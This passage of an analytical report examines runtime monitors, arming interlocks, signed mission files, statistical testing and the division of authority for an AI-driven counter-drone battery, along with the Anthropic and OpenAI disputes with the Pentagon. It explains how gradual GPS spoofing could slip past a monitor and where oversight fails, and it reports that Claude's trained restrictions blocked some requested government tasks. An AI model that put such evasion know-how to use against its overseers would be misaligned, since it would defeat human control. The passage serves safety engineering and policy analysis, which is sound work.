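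The condition also depends on a correct value for x. Barak Or (2026) points out in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* that a barrier condition alone cannot establish whether the estimate of the vehicle's state is valid or whether the site's rules permit the action.

### The boundary margin

If the depot's monitor waits until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible, it can let interceptors fly closer to the line. The distance it needs has three parts: the error in the measured position, the distance flown before the brakes act, and the braking distance. Or uses the same kind of sum to decide when a warehouse robot must stop. For an interceptor with a position error of up to 10 metres, a delay of 0.5 seconds, a speed of 60 metres per second and braking at 20 metres per second squared:

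10 + (60 × 0.5) + 60² / (2 × 20) = 10 + 30 + 90 = 130 metres

If the line is 2 km from the depot, the monitor must therefore intervene at 1,870 metres. The battery still has two chances to hit an attacker, because the second interceptor would meet the attacker about 1,020 metres out.

The margin changes a lot with small changes in the equipment:

| Change to the interceptor | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 130 m |
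| The delay rises to 1 second | 160 m |
| The position error rises to 50 metres | 170 m |
| The speed rises to 80 metres per second | 210 m |
| Braking falls to 10 metres per second squared | 220 m |
| The interceptor has to turn away because it cannot stop in the air | 220 m |

The last row assumes a turn with a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², which gives a radius of 180 metres. If the commander moves the line in to 1 km, any margin above 200 metres leaves the battery with no useful shot, because even the furthest interception would happen within 800 metres, which is too late. Better brakes may therefore help a commander who wants a tight line more than better targeting software would.

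The 10 metres must also be the maximum error rather than the average. If the manufacturer's quoted error covers only 95 per cent of readings, one reading in 20 may be worse.

### Arming barriers and signed orders

A monitor that can only send the guidance software a stop command depends on that software to execute it. To enforce a limit, the monitor has to control something physical, such as the current that launches the interceptor or arms its explosive charge.

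Ordinary munitions already work on a similar principle. American safety rules for fuzes generally require at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions, such as launch acceleration and spin in flight. A shell dropped on a concrete floor should therefore stay safe. At the depot, the charge could arm only if a mechanical switch had sensed a launch and the monitor was supplying current through a separate circuit. If the monitor broke or lost power, the current would stop and the charge would stay safe.

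Nuclear weapons use coded locks called permissive action links. The locks are meant to separate possession from authority, so that soldiers who guard a weapon, or terrorists who steal it, cannot arm it without a code that somebody else holds. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962.

A coded lock works only if its code is handled properly. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not slow a launch. The Air Force denies this. Whoever is right, people who fear being too slow will look for ways around a lock.

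Digital signatures can give a conventional weapon a similar separation. The commander's headquarters writes a mission file that lists the area, the permitted targets, the cap on launches and an expiry time, then signs it with a secret key. The monitor holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If the targeting software or an intruder changes even one digit of the boundary, the signature no longer matches and the monitor rejects the file. Each file also needs a serial number so that nobody can reload an earlier version with looser limits.

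Expiry dates need a clock that an enemy cannot turn back, so the system cannot rely only on satellite time. If a file expires during an attack, the depot can lose its automatic defence, so the crew needs a warning and a replacement file well beforehand. A valid signature identifies who approved the limits but does not guarantee that they were sensible.

The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised people. Typical measures include seals that show when someone has opened a case and circuits that erase secret keys if anyone does. A hostile state that captures an interceptor and has plenty of time may still get in. Each interceptor should therefore have its own keys, so that breaking into one does not give the enemy control of the rest.

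### How much checking the software needs

The Department of Defense also requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, its system safety standard. Under the standard, how rigorously engineers must check software depends on both the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has. The table shows how this might apply at the depot if an accident could kill someone.

| Control the software has | Depot example | Safety work required |
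|---|---|---|
| It controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can step in in time | Targeting software fires interceptors directly | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| It controls dangerous hardware, but an independent mechanism has time to step in | The same software behind one monitor | The same |
| It issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant independent protection | The same software behind a monitor and a separate arming circuit | The same, without analysis of the code |
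| It supplies safety-related information that people use in decisions | Software labels radar tracks for the duty officer | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| It has no effect on safety | Software counts spare parts | None |

The standard calls the software in the top row "autonomous" based on whether anything can intervene, whereas Directive 3000.09 defines the term by who selects the target.

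When lives are at stake, adding one monitor does not reduce the work required on the targeting software. This seems right, since a single monitor can fail. But analysing a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which comes mostly from numbers set in training. Designers therefore have a strong reason to add independent barriers and to put the most critical decisions in a monitor small enough to analyse fully.

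The fourth row is harder to defend because it assumes that people will weigh the software's information against something else, but the officer may see only a label and have 20 seconds to decide. An engineer who expects officers to approve almost every label should treat the software as if it controlled the launch.

### What a monitor cannot check

Even a perfectly built monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor that watches a system and stops it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens, such as "never cross the line", so any violation occurs at a definite moment. Such a monitor cannot enforce "always defend the depot eventually", because at any given moment the battery might still do it later. Monitors that can also hold back actions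 and release them later can enforce somewhat more.

The monitor must also be able to detect the bad thing. An appendix to *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists rules for a language model that directs machines at a military checkpoint, and they vary widely in how easily a monitor could check them:

| Rule for the checkpoint | What a monitor would have to detect |
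|---|---|
| Do not pursue people beyond the perimeter without authorisation | Position and a valid approval |
| Stay out of restricted zones unless there is a verified threat | Position, but also whether the threat is real |
| Only observe and report if noncombatants may be present | Who is a civilian |
| Use no lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent | What a person intends |

A simple monitor can enforce the perimeter rule. For the other rules, the framework uses a second language model to judge the first one's decisions. The second model may catch some mistakes, but it is far too large to analyse completely and may misread a picture in the same way as the first. It is better to treat it as an extra reviewer than as a monitor in Anderson's sense.

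*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that enforces social, legal and ethical rules written in a formal notation, with an assistive robot as its example. Such a notation can specify exactly what a machine must do when a civilian is present, but the software cannot apply that rule reliably if the sensors cannot distinguish a farmer from a soldier.

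At the depot, the monitor can check position, time, the number of launches and whether a guard has recently reported the road empty. It cannot check whether the guard's report is correct.

### False blocks

A monitor can also stop a weapon that was working correctly. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. False alarms matter less in some other machines. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which can reopen unnecessarily without much harm but must not close on somebody.

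Small error rates add up because monitors check so often. Suppose the depot's monitor checks each interceptor ten times a second and wrongly blocks it once in 10,000 checks. A 55-second flight involves 550 checks, so the monitor would wrongly end about 5 per cent of such flights. With three chances to hit each attacker, the share of attackers that gets through would rise from 0.8 to about 1.2 per cent.

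The monitor could instead wait for three bad readings in a row. If the errors are independent, this almost eliminates false blocks, but it delays genuine ones by 0.2 seconds and adds 12 metres to the boundary margin. Waiting is less useful if a faulty sensor gives the same wrong reading for several seconds.

### False positions

An enemy can also feed the monitor a false position. In 2013 a University of Texas team used fake satellite signals to steer a yacht off course while its instruments still showed it on course. The team changed the signals gradually, so the equipment raised no alarm.

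A monitor can compare the satellite position with one from motion sensors, which need no outside signal but drift over time. If the monitor disarms the interceptor only when the gap between the two positions grows by more than 20 metres in any ten seconds, an enemy could still shift the satellite position by almost 2 metres per second. That adds up to about 110 metres over a 55-second flight, so the boundary margin would have to grow from 130 to 240 metres. The error increases with flight time, and a drone that patrols for an hour could end up more than 7 km from the position its monitor calculates.

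### Unsafe fallbacks

A backup manoeuvre must stay safe until someone takes over or the vehicle comes to rest. A ground robot can often stop where it is, and an aircraft can circle, but the monitor must turn an interceptor back while it still has enough charge to reach its empty field.

Two safe manoeuvres can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers and avoiding the ground takes priority, the aircraft may cross the boundary to do so. A single integrated monitor might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more, take longer to develop, and be harder to analyse completely because it would be bigger.

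The monitor can also give control back too soon. If it turns an interceptor away from the boundary and then returns control to guidance software that heads straight for the boundary again, the interceptor could keep turning back and forth until its battery runs out. An interceptor that has triggered the boundary check should stay disarmed for the rest of its flight, even though this will sometimes waste a shot.

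### Proposals from 2026

Several papers from 2026 propose extending these ideas from flight safety to wider questions of authority. The most ambitious, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), proposes turning a military mission plan into a signed legal document with clauses that a machine can check. A dedicated chip in the vehicle would test each manoeuvre against those clauses, with or without a radio link, and the vehicle's authority would lapse at limits set in the plan. For some kinds of attack, the system could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

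The design's strengths are that it puts enforcement outside the software that acts and keeps working under jamming, but it is still only a design. Its military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, the chip is the subject of a provisional patent application, and the application to lethal weapons is left to a later paper. In November 2026, simulations were still running, and the team had not yet published a formal specification or a full account of the attacks that the system must withstand. Blycha and colleagues rightly leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, since a chip cannot make them.

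A proposal by Or, who runs a company called STATE16, sets out a common record for each decision about whether to let a machine act. The record would contain the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the active limits, the evidence, the decision and any fallback. The decision could be to authorise, change or block the action, refer it to a person, or switch to a fallback. The proposal is meant as a way to compare systems, not as working software. It could still improve the depot's records by showing when the battery fired on evidence that was too old or too weak, even if the interceptor happened to hit the right target.

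Some enforcement products already exist for ordinary software agents. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that the chip maker NVIDIA launched in September 2026. It confines each agent to a restricted part of a computer, and NVIDIA states that separate hardware can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave. Several robotics companies are building with the platform. A weapon could also use separate hardware, but isolating a program does not bring down an interceptor already flying towards a town at 60 metres per second.

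An army that wants this kind of protection soon can combine existing parts: a small monitor on its own processor, a boundary margin based on measured braking, a separate arming circuit and signed files that expire. A supplier that offers an enforcement chip should be able to demonstrate it on the actual weapon, with the radio jammed and the targeting software altered to cross the boundary.

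## Testing the limits and re-approving after changes

Such a demonstration would show that the chip can stop an interceptor at the boundary. Testers would still need separate evidence that the targeting software picks the right targets and that the duty officer would notice if it didn't.

Suppose the battery makes 100 test flights and no interceptor crosses the line on the map. The monitor may have worked, or the targeting software may never have sent an interceptor near the line, in which case the flights didn't test the monitor. If the officer called off three bad shots during those flights, the record would show no unintended engagements, even though the software made three mistakes.

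| Question | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the battery work? | Fly attack drones and harmless aircraft past it, with simulated launches and nobody intervening | It fires at a harmless aircraft or misses an attacker |
| Does the monitor stop it at the limits? | Replace the targeting software with a version that tries to break every limit | An interceptor launches, arms or flies where it should not |
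| Does the officer step in when needed? | Run timed drills in which some of the proposed targets are wrong | The officer approves a wrong target or stops the shot too late |

Testers should test the monitor with values just inside and just outside each limit, such as objects flying at 40 and 39 metres per second, or a mission file one second before and after it expires. They should repeat this for every way of launching an interceptor, with the link cut, the clock wrong and the position signal missing. The monitor is small enough for engineers to list most of these cases, and they should treat any failure as a fault to fix. Testers should also measure the current in the arming circuit, because a message that the monitor blocked a launch could be wrong.

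Drills with planted errors can measure the officer's decisions, but some should also include sending a real abort command to an interceptor in flight, because a correct decision to abort has no effect if the button doesn't work.

Nobody can list every object that the targeting software might see, so testers have to estimate its error rate from a sample.

### How many trials are enough

The earlier estimate of unintended engagements at the depot assumed that the battery mistakes one harmless object in 200 for a target. If that is the true rate, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (199/200)ⁿ. Testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

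n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6

If the battery completes 598 trials without an error, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 200. This means that a battery with an error rate of 1 in 200 or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that this battery has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

One error changes the result a lot. With one error in 598 trials, testers can only say that the rate is below about 1 in 126. The test also fails many good batteries, since one that errs only once in 1,000 trials has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one error in 598. Testers can allow for a few errors if they run more trials:

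| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a battery with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

Testers have to choose how many errors they will allow before they start. If they plan 598 trials with no errors allowed, but extend the test to 947 trials when they see one error, a battery with an error rate of 1 in 200 will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. If engineers correct the fault that caused the error, the software is a new version and the trial count restarts at zero.

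The depot's crew could run 598 trials in just over six days by disarming the interceptors and leaving the software running, because about four harmless objects enter the area each hour.

### Why 598 passes can mislead

Six days of ordinary traffic may include the same few aircraft in the same weather. Suppose the software makes mistakes only in fog, when it misidentifies one harmless object in ten, and the depot has fog 5 per cent of the time. Its overall error rate would be 1 in 200. It would make no errors in a clear week, but during a foggy 12-hour watch it would misidentify about five of the 48 objects that entered the area.

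Trials on the same day also tend to give similar results, because they share the weather, crew and radar settings. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per day and ρ measures how similar results from the same day are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If testers fly 26 passes a day for 23 days and ρ is 0.1, they divide by 3.5. Their 598 trials then count as only about 171 independent ones, enough to show an error rate below roughly 1 in 58. Spreading the same number of passes over more days would give them better evidence.

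The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), recommends planning trials statistically to learn as much as possible from scarce resources. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. If the depot's commander wants separate assurance for day, night, rain and jamming, testers need 2,392 trials and will probably have to simulate many of them.

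However, even a million simulated passes measure only the error rate in the simulator. If its fog is thinner than real fog, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. DOT&E therefore wants testers to keep comparing simulations with physical tests. Counting errors is a weak way to do this, because 60 live flights without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 1 in 20. Testers could learn more by comparing the software's confidence scores on the same flights, simulated and live.

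An enemy who adapts is harder to test for, because random trials reveal little about how the battery will perform against someone searching for a weakness. Suppose one flight pattern in 1,000 causes the battery to fire at friendly aircraft. There is a 55 per cent chance that 598 random trials would miss it, but an enemy who finds it can use it in every attack. The Directive requires confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries", so testers should include a team acting as the enemy that can study the battery and change tactics after each attempt. The team can report which tricks worked and how long they took to find, but it cannot put a 95 per cent confidence level on what a future enemy will do.

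### The drone boat accidents of 2025

Two US Navy tests in 2025 went wrong in ways that an error rate would not have predicted. In July, off California, a drone boat stalled during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to videos obtained by Reuters. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea.

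Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, according to DroneXL (2025). The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but declined medical treatment. The drone's autonomous mode may somehow have switched on near the shore, according to an account quoted on a blog, Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*. That mode required the drone to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it would have sped away while still tied to the support boat, whose captain had no way to take control of it.

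If this account is right, a safety rule that may have worked well at sea was dangerous under tow and helped to cause the accident. On a towrope shorter than 80 metres, the boat could not comply with the rule however it steered.

The Department of Defense has terms for this kind of problem. An operating state describes a system's status, such as "under tow" or "autonomous". A state transition matrix shows which states the system can move between. For the depot's battery, it might look like this, with each cell showing who or what can make the change:

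| From | To safe | To manual | To automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Duty officer | Nobody |
| Manual | Duty officer or monitor | – | Duty officer |
| Automatic | Duty officer or monitor | Duty officer | – |

Suppose an update lets the software switch from manual to automatic mode when it detects more than three attackers. Both modes existed before the update, so testing each one separately might reveal no problem. But a radar fault that made a flock of birds register as four attackers could now start automatic fire.

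### What the American rules require after a change

The Directive requires regression tests after any change made since a weapon's initial operational tests, to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. These tests must also identify any new operating states, using automated tools where feasible. DOT&E can direct extra tests of each new or revised state, and a change to the transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

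A weapon that has been through senior review may also need to repeat both stages if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Department of Defense does not define "substantially".

Suppose the enemy introduces an attack drone with a different tail, and engineers retrain the battery's target recogniser on 5,000 pictures of it. The retraining changes the numbers inside a neural network but none of the code. The regression tests still apply, and the 598 trials of the old version don't establish the new version's error rate, because the new version may fail on different objects.

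An average error rate can hide such failures. Suppose the old recogniser misidentified three harmless objects in 1,000 recorded tracks, and the new one misidentifies two. If the three were large birds and the two are friendly helicopters with people on board, the update has made the battery more dangerous. Testers should run both versions on the same recordings and check every object that the two versions identify differently.

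Retraining would not trigger senior review for the battery at the staffed depot, which is exempt. If the battery guarded an unstaffed depot under a senior approval, the answer would depend on the change:

| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the recogniser on the same types of drone | Probably not |
| The recogniser learns to target small commercial quadcopters as well | Probably, because the targets have changed |
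| The battery moves from the desert to the edge of a town | Probably, because the environment has changed |
| Engineers replace the recogniser with a different kind of network | Probably, because the algorithm has changed |

The Directive does not specify whether retraining that changes only a network's weights produces a different algorithm, so it is unclear whether such retraining requires another senior review. Reviewers could settle this in advance by specifying the approved targets and sites and the error rate that each new version must meet. Engineers could then retrain within those limits without another senior review, but they would still have to test each version.

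### Fast updates and one-time approval

The Directive also requires tests of weapons that use AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. This is sensible when an enemy can change its drones in weeks. Officials are also pressing for faster action. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quoted a spokesperson who said that the counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy".

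Armed forces buy hardware over decades, but they patch software on a cycle of weeks to months and may need to update AI models within hours. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch a "lifecycle paradox".

Collecting 598 live passes at the depot takes about 150 of the 168 hours in a week. If engineers updated the recogniser weekly, each version would be in service for only about 18 hours after its tests before being replaced. Replaying recorded tracks would take minutes, but old recordings may not include the enemy's newest drone.

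Recordings also become less useful as engineers keep testing against them. Suppose engineers try 20 retrained versions, each with a true error rate of 1 in 200. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version completes 598 trials without an error. Testers should therefore keep some recordings that the engineers never see, and use them only to test the version the engineers want to field.

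An army that can reprogram a weapon in a day can still test the update before relying on it. During testing, the new recogniser could propose targets for the officer's approval while the old one continued to control the automatic mode. But if the old version missed half of the enemy's new drones, the army could lose the depot by waiting a week. Using a partly tested update might then be less risky, especially over empty ground and for a fixed period.

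Sofia and colleagues propose continuous assurance and incremental certification, with demonstrations of incremental certification planned for 2027 to 2029. They work at fortiss, a German research institute that offers to be a technical partner. The approach should suit software made of separate parts, since engineers can concentrate on the parts that an update affects. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because retraining can change the network's response to almost any image. Sofia and colleagues also expect software updates to change the logic that enforces rules of engagement. At the depot, that logic would include the monitor, which should change much less often than the recogniser because it has to limit the effects of the recogniser's mistakes.

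One-time approval would work even less well for systems that learn in the field. If ten batteries each learned from their own surroundings, the army would soon have ten different weapons and would learn little about the others by testing one. The army could instead collect data from all ten, retrain one recogniser, test it and install the same fixed version in every battery.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes Pentagon rules that have been in force since 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by people. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test the software.

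These records could show that the same AI model wrote both the depot's boundary check and its tests, which a normal code review might miss. The model could make the same mistake about the boundary in both, and the faulty check would then pass. For a retrained recogniser, whose code has not changed, the dataset record and new trials matter more than human review.

### Monitoring after fielding

Before approving a weapon for fielding, senior reviewers must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes that call for more testing. The Directive leaves others to set the thresholds for action.

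At the depot, the log of each decision should include the software version and the raw sensor data, so that engineers can replay a bad decision and check whether a new version would repeat it. They could not do this if the logs contained only the final labels.

The crew should also report near misses, such as when the monitor blocks a launch against a friendly drone. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. If commanders punish crews for reporting near misses, crews will report fewer of them even though just as many happen.

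If the crew leaves the software running at all times, with the interceptors disarmed outside alerts, it can count wrong labels and stop automatic fire when there are too many. About 672 harmless objects pass in a week, so an error rate of 1 in 200 would produce an average of 3.4 wrong labels. If the limit is nine in a week and errors are independent, the crew would reach it in fewer than 1 per cent of weeks at that error rate. The chance of reaching nine in the first week would be 68 per cent if the error rate tripled but only 24 per cent if it doubled, so the crew should also track the total over several weeks.

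Automatic fire should stop after a single unintended engagement, a single launch that the monitor should have blocked, or a single change of state that nobody ordered. The depot could then go back to an earlier version of the software, if that version does not share the fault, or require approval for every shot. Requiring approval weakens the defence in a mass attack, because one officer can approve only three targets in time. The crew should therefore rehearse the fallback in advance.

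### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

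The office has since recovered some capacity. *Weapon Systems Testing* (Government Accountability Office, 2026) breaks down the authorised civilian posts by team, and the January 2026 figures add up to 45. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers. That still leaves almost four programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts.

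GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing, although they had also streamlined some processes. Staff told the auditors that they were covering more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense noted gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that a drone defence has to withstand.

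The office oversees little of the Pentagon's fast-track buying. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route were on the office's list in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Some staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests, but their concern is not evidence that any service has done so.

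Autonomous weapons must go through rigorous testing whether or not DOT&E oversees them, so a battery that is not on DOT&E's oversight list still needs it. But the service that wants the weapon may then be the only one judging the results. The rules on changes also depend on DOT&E, because the extra tests of new operating states are done "as directed by" that office. If its staff are too busy to examine an update that lets the battery switch itself to automatic, they may never order the test that would reveal the danger.

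Congress has tried to protect the office's budget. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic lawmakers argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting the act's requirements, and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. In June, the office was still analysing its staffing and workload.

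Outsiders now find it harder to check the office's work. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports, and the Pentagon described the removal as a security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August and published its own copies.

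## Who may set, loosen or remove the limits

An army has to decide which people may change which limits, because a monitor and signed mission files can stop the depot's software from changing its limits but cannot stop the person who holds the signing key from doing so. That person might raise the cap on launches for a good reason, or because a superior has complained about caution.

### What each holder knows and how fast it can act

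| Holder | What it knows best | How fast it can act | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the duty officer) | Current radar tracks and radio traffic | Seconds | The commander and military law |
| Depot commander | The ground, the road and friendly flight plans | Minutes to hours | Senior officers and military law |
| Senior officials | Test results and legal reviews from many sites | Weeks to months, or less with a waiver | The president and Congress |
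| Legislature | What the Pentagon reports and hearings uncover | Months to years | Voters |
| AI supplier | How the software was trained and how it tends to fail | Hours, if it runs the software on its own servers | Shareholders, customers and the courts |

An attack drone reaches the depot 120 seconds after the battery detects it, so in practice only the duty officer can change a limit during an attack, and everyone else has to decide beforehand. The officer also has the strongest reason to loosen a limit, because the drones are flying towards the officer's own position.

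Senior officials have more time and better evidence, but their superiors may want speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

Congress is the slowest and depends heavily on what others tell it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes an executive order of 20 November 2026 that could reduce what Congress hears. The order requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

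### Dividing the power at the depot

A sensible starting rule is that people close to the fighting may tighten limits, but only someone further away may loosen them. The table applies this rule to the battery.

| Change | Who may make it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire, or shrink the area for later launches | Duty officer | The officer reports it to the commander afterwards |
| Return to the limits in the signed mission file | Duty officer | The monitor accepts nothing looser than the file |
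| Loosen a limit within the range that testers have covered | Depot commander | A second officer also signs, and the change expires |
| Loosen a limit beyond that range, or add a type of target | Senior officials | New tests come first |
| Keep the automatic mode after the staff leave | Senior officials | Congress receives notice of any waiver |
| Remove a requirement set by statute | Congress | Members vote in public |
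| Retrain or replace the AI model | The supplier proposes it, and the army tests and installs it | The crew keeps the previous version |
| Switch the battery off from outside | Nobody outside the chain of command | The supplier can send an urgent warning |

A limit may prove too tight in the middle of an attack. If 40 drones arrive and the battery may launch only 12 interceptors, the commander will probably not have time to sign a new file of limits. The commander could instead sign two files in advance, the second with a cap of 60 launches but the same area and target types. The officer could switch to the second file when the radar shows more than 12 attackers. An enemy might trigger the switch with decoys, but the battery would still operate under limits that the commander had accepted and testers had tried.

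### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

This division gives the supplier no say in how the army uses the battery. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep some say over how the Pentagon used its language model, Claude. American forces had used Claude in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic refused to relax contract terms barring the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

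In a statement of 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company restricting military operations.

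These arguments are about different questions. A supplier may know better than generals do how often its model misreads a picture, which is a good reason to require the army to hear its evidence. But that knowledge doesn't entitle the supplier to decide which risks a country takes in a war. The Pentagon's argument, meanwhile, doesn't show that the model works.

Besides ending the contract when the talks failed, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked these measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and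 baseless’*, reported that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in what Fortune's *Judge* (2026) had described as a separate and narrower case. The court upheld a supply chain risk label that the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic under a 2018 law. Stanciuc reported the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation that was already under way.

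The majority concluded that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said in September that it was considering further review.

Both courts left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers, so a supplier's refusal limits only its own product. Because of the appeals ruling, a company that insists on a limit now risks losing business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

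### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026). The uses OpenAI said it ruled out included directing autonomous weapons, but the contract language was looser. It allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

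That condition matters because the 2023 Directive requires appropriate human judgment but not human control of each shot. If no other rule required human control of the depot's battery, the clause would not forbid OpenAI's model from running it. OpenAI replied to similar criticism that its agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening the Directive later would not loosen the contract. That wording still adds little to the 2023 rules.

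OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safety software, and would not install them on devices in the field. This may restrict weapons more than the clause does, since an interceptor cannot reach a distant server when its communications are jammed. But it would not prevent a cloud model from choosing targets for a battery that still had a connection.

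Anthropic asked the Pentagon to accept a limit stricter than existing policy, while OpenAI mostly tied its limit to that policy. The Pentagon conceded less under OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also kept more technical control over its model than a supplier that hands over a copy.

### What NSPM-11 changes for suppliers and commanders

About three months after these negotiations, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the Directive's update. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure this.

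Safety is a strong argument for part of this rule. If the supplier could switch off the depot's battery remotely, an intruder who broke into the supplier's network could do the same during an attack. Requiring approval for modifications also fits the ordinary practice of testing an update before relying on it. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in every copy of its software. It should have a duty to warn the army at once, and the crew should have the authority to stop automatic fire when warned.

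It is less clear how the rule applies to refusals trained into a model before delivery. The supplier does nothing at the moment of refusal, but the training it gave the model still prevents the use. The safety software that OpenAI runs around its models raises a similar problem. An agency could treat either as a forbidden capability, or accept it as a known feature of the product it chose to buy.

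The memorandum also requires AI to be steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Neither definition specifies who steers the system or how quickly a correction must work. An army might call the battery controllable if it reviewed the depot's logs each evening and changed the software overnight, even though nobody could call off an interceptor. Steerability can also undermine a limit, because whoever can give a system new objectives may be able to make it exceed that limit.

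The text makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not add a duty about who is responsible for a strike. It also orders an updated Directive that respects the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, leaving no obvious place for a machine.

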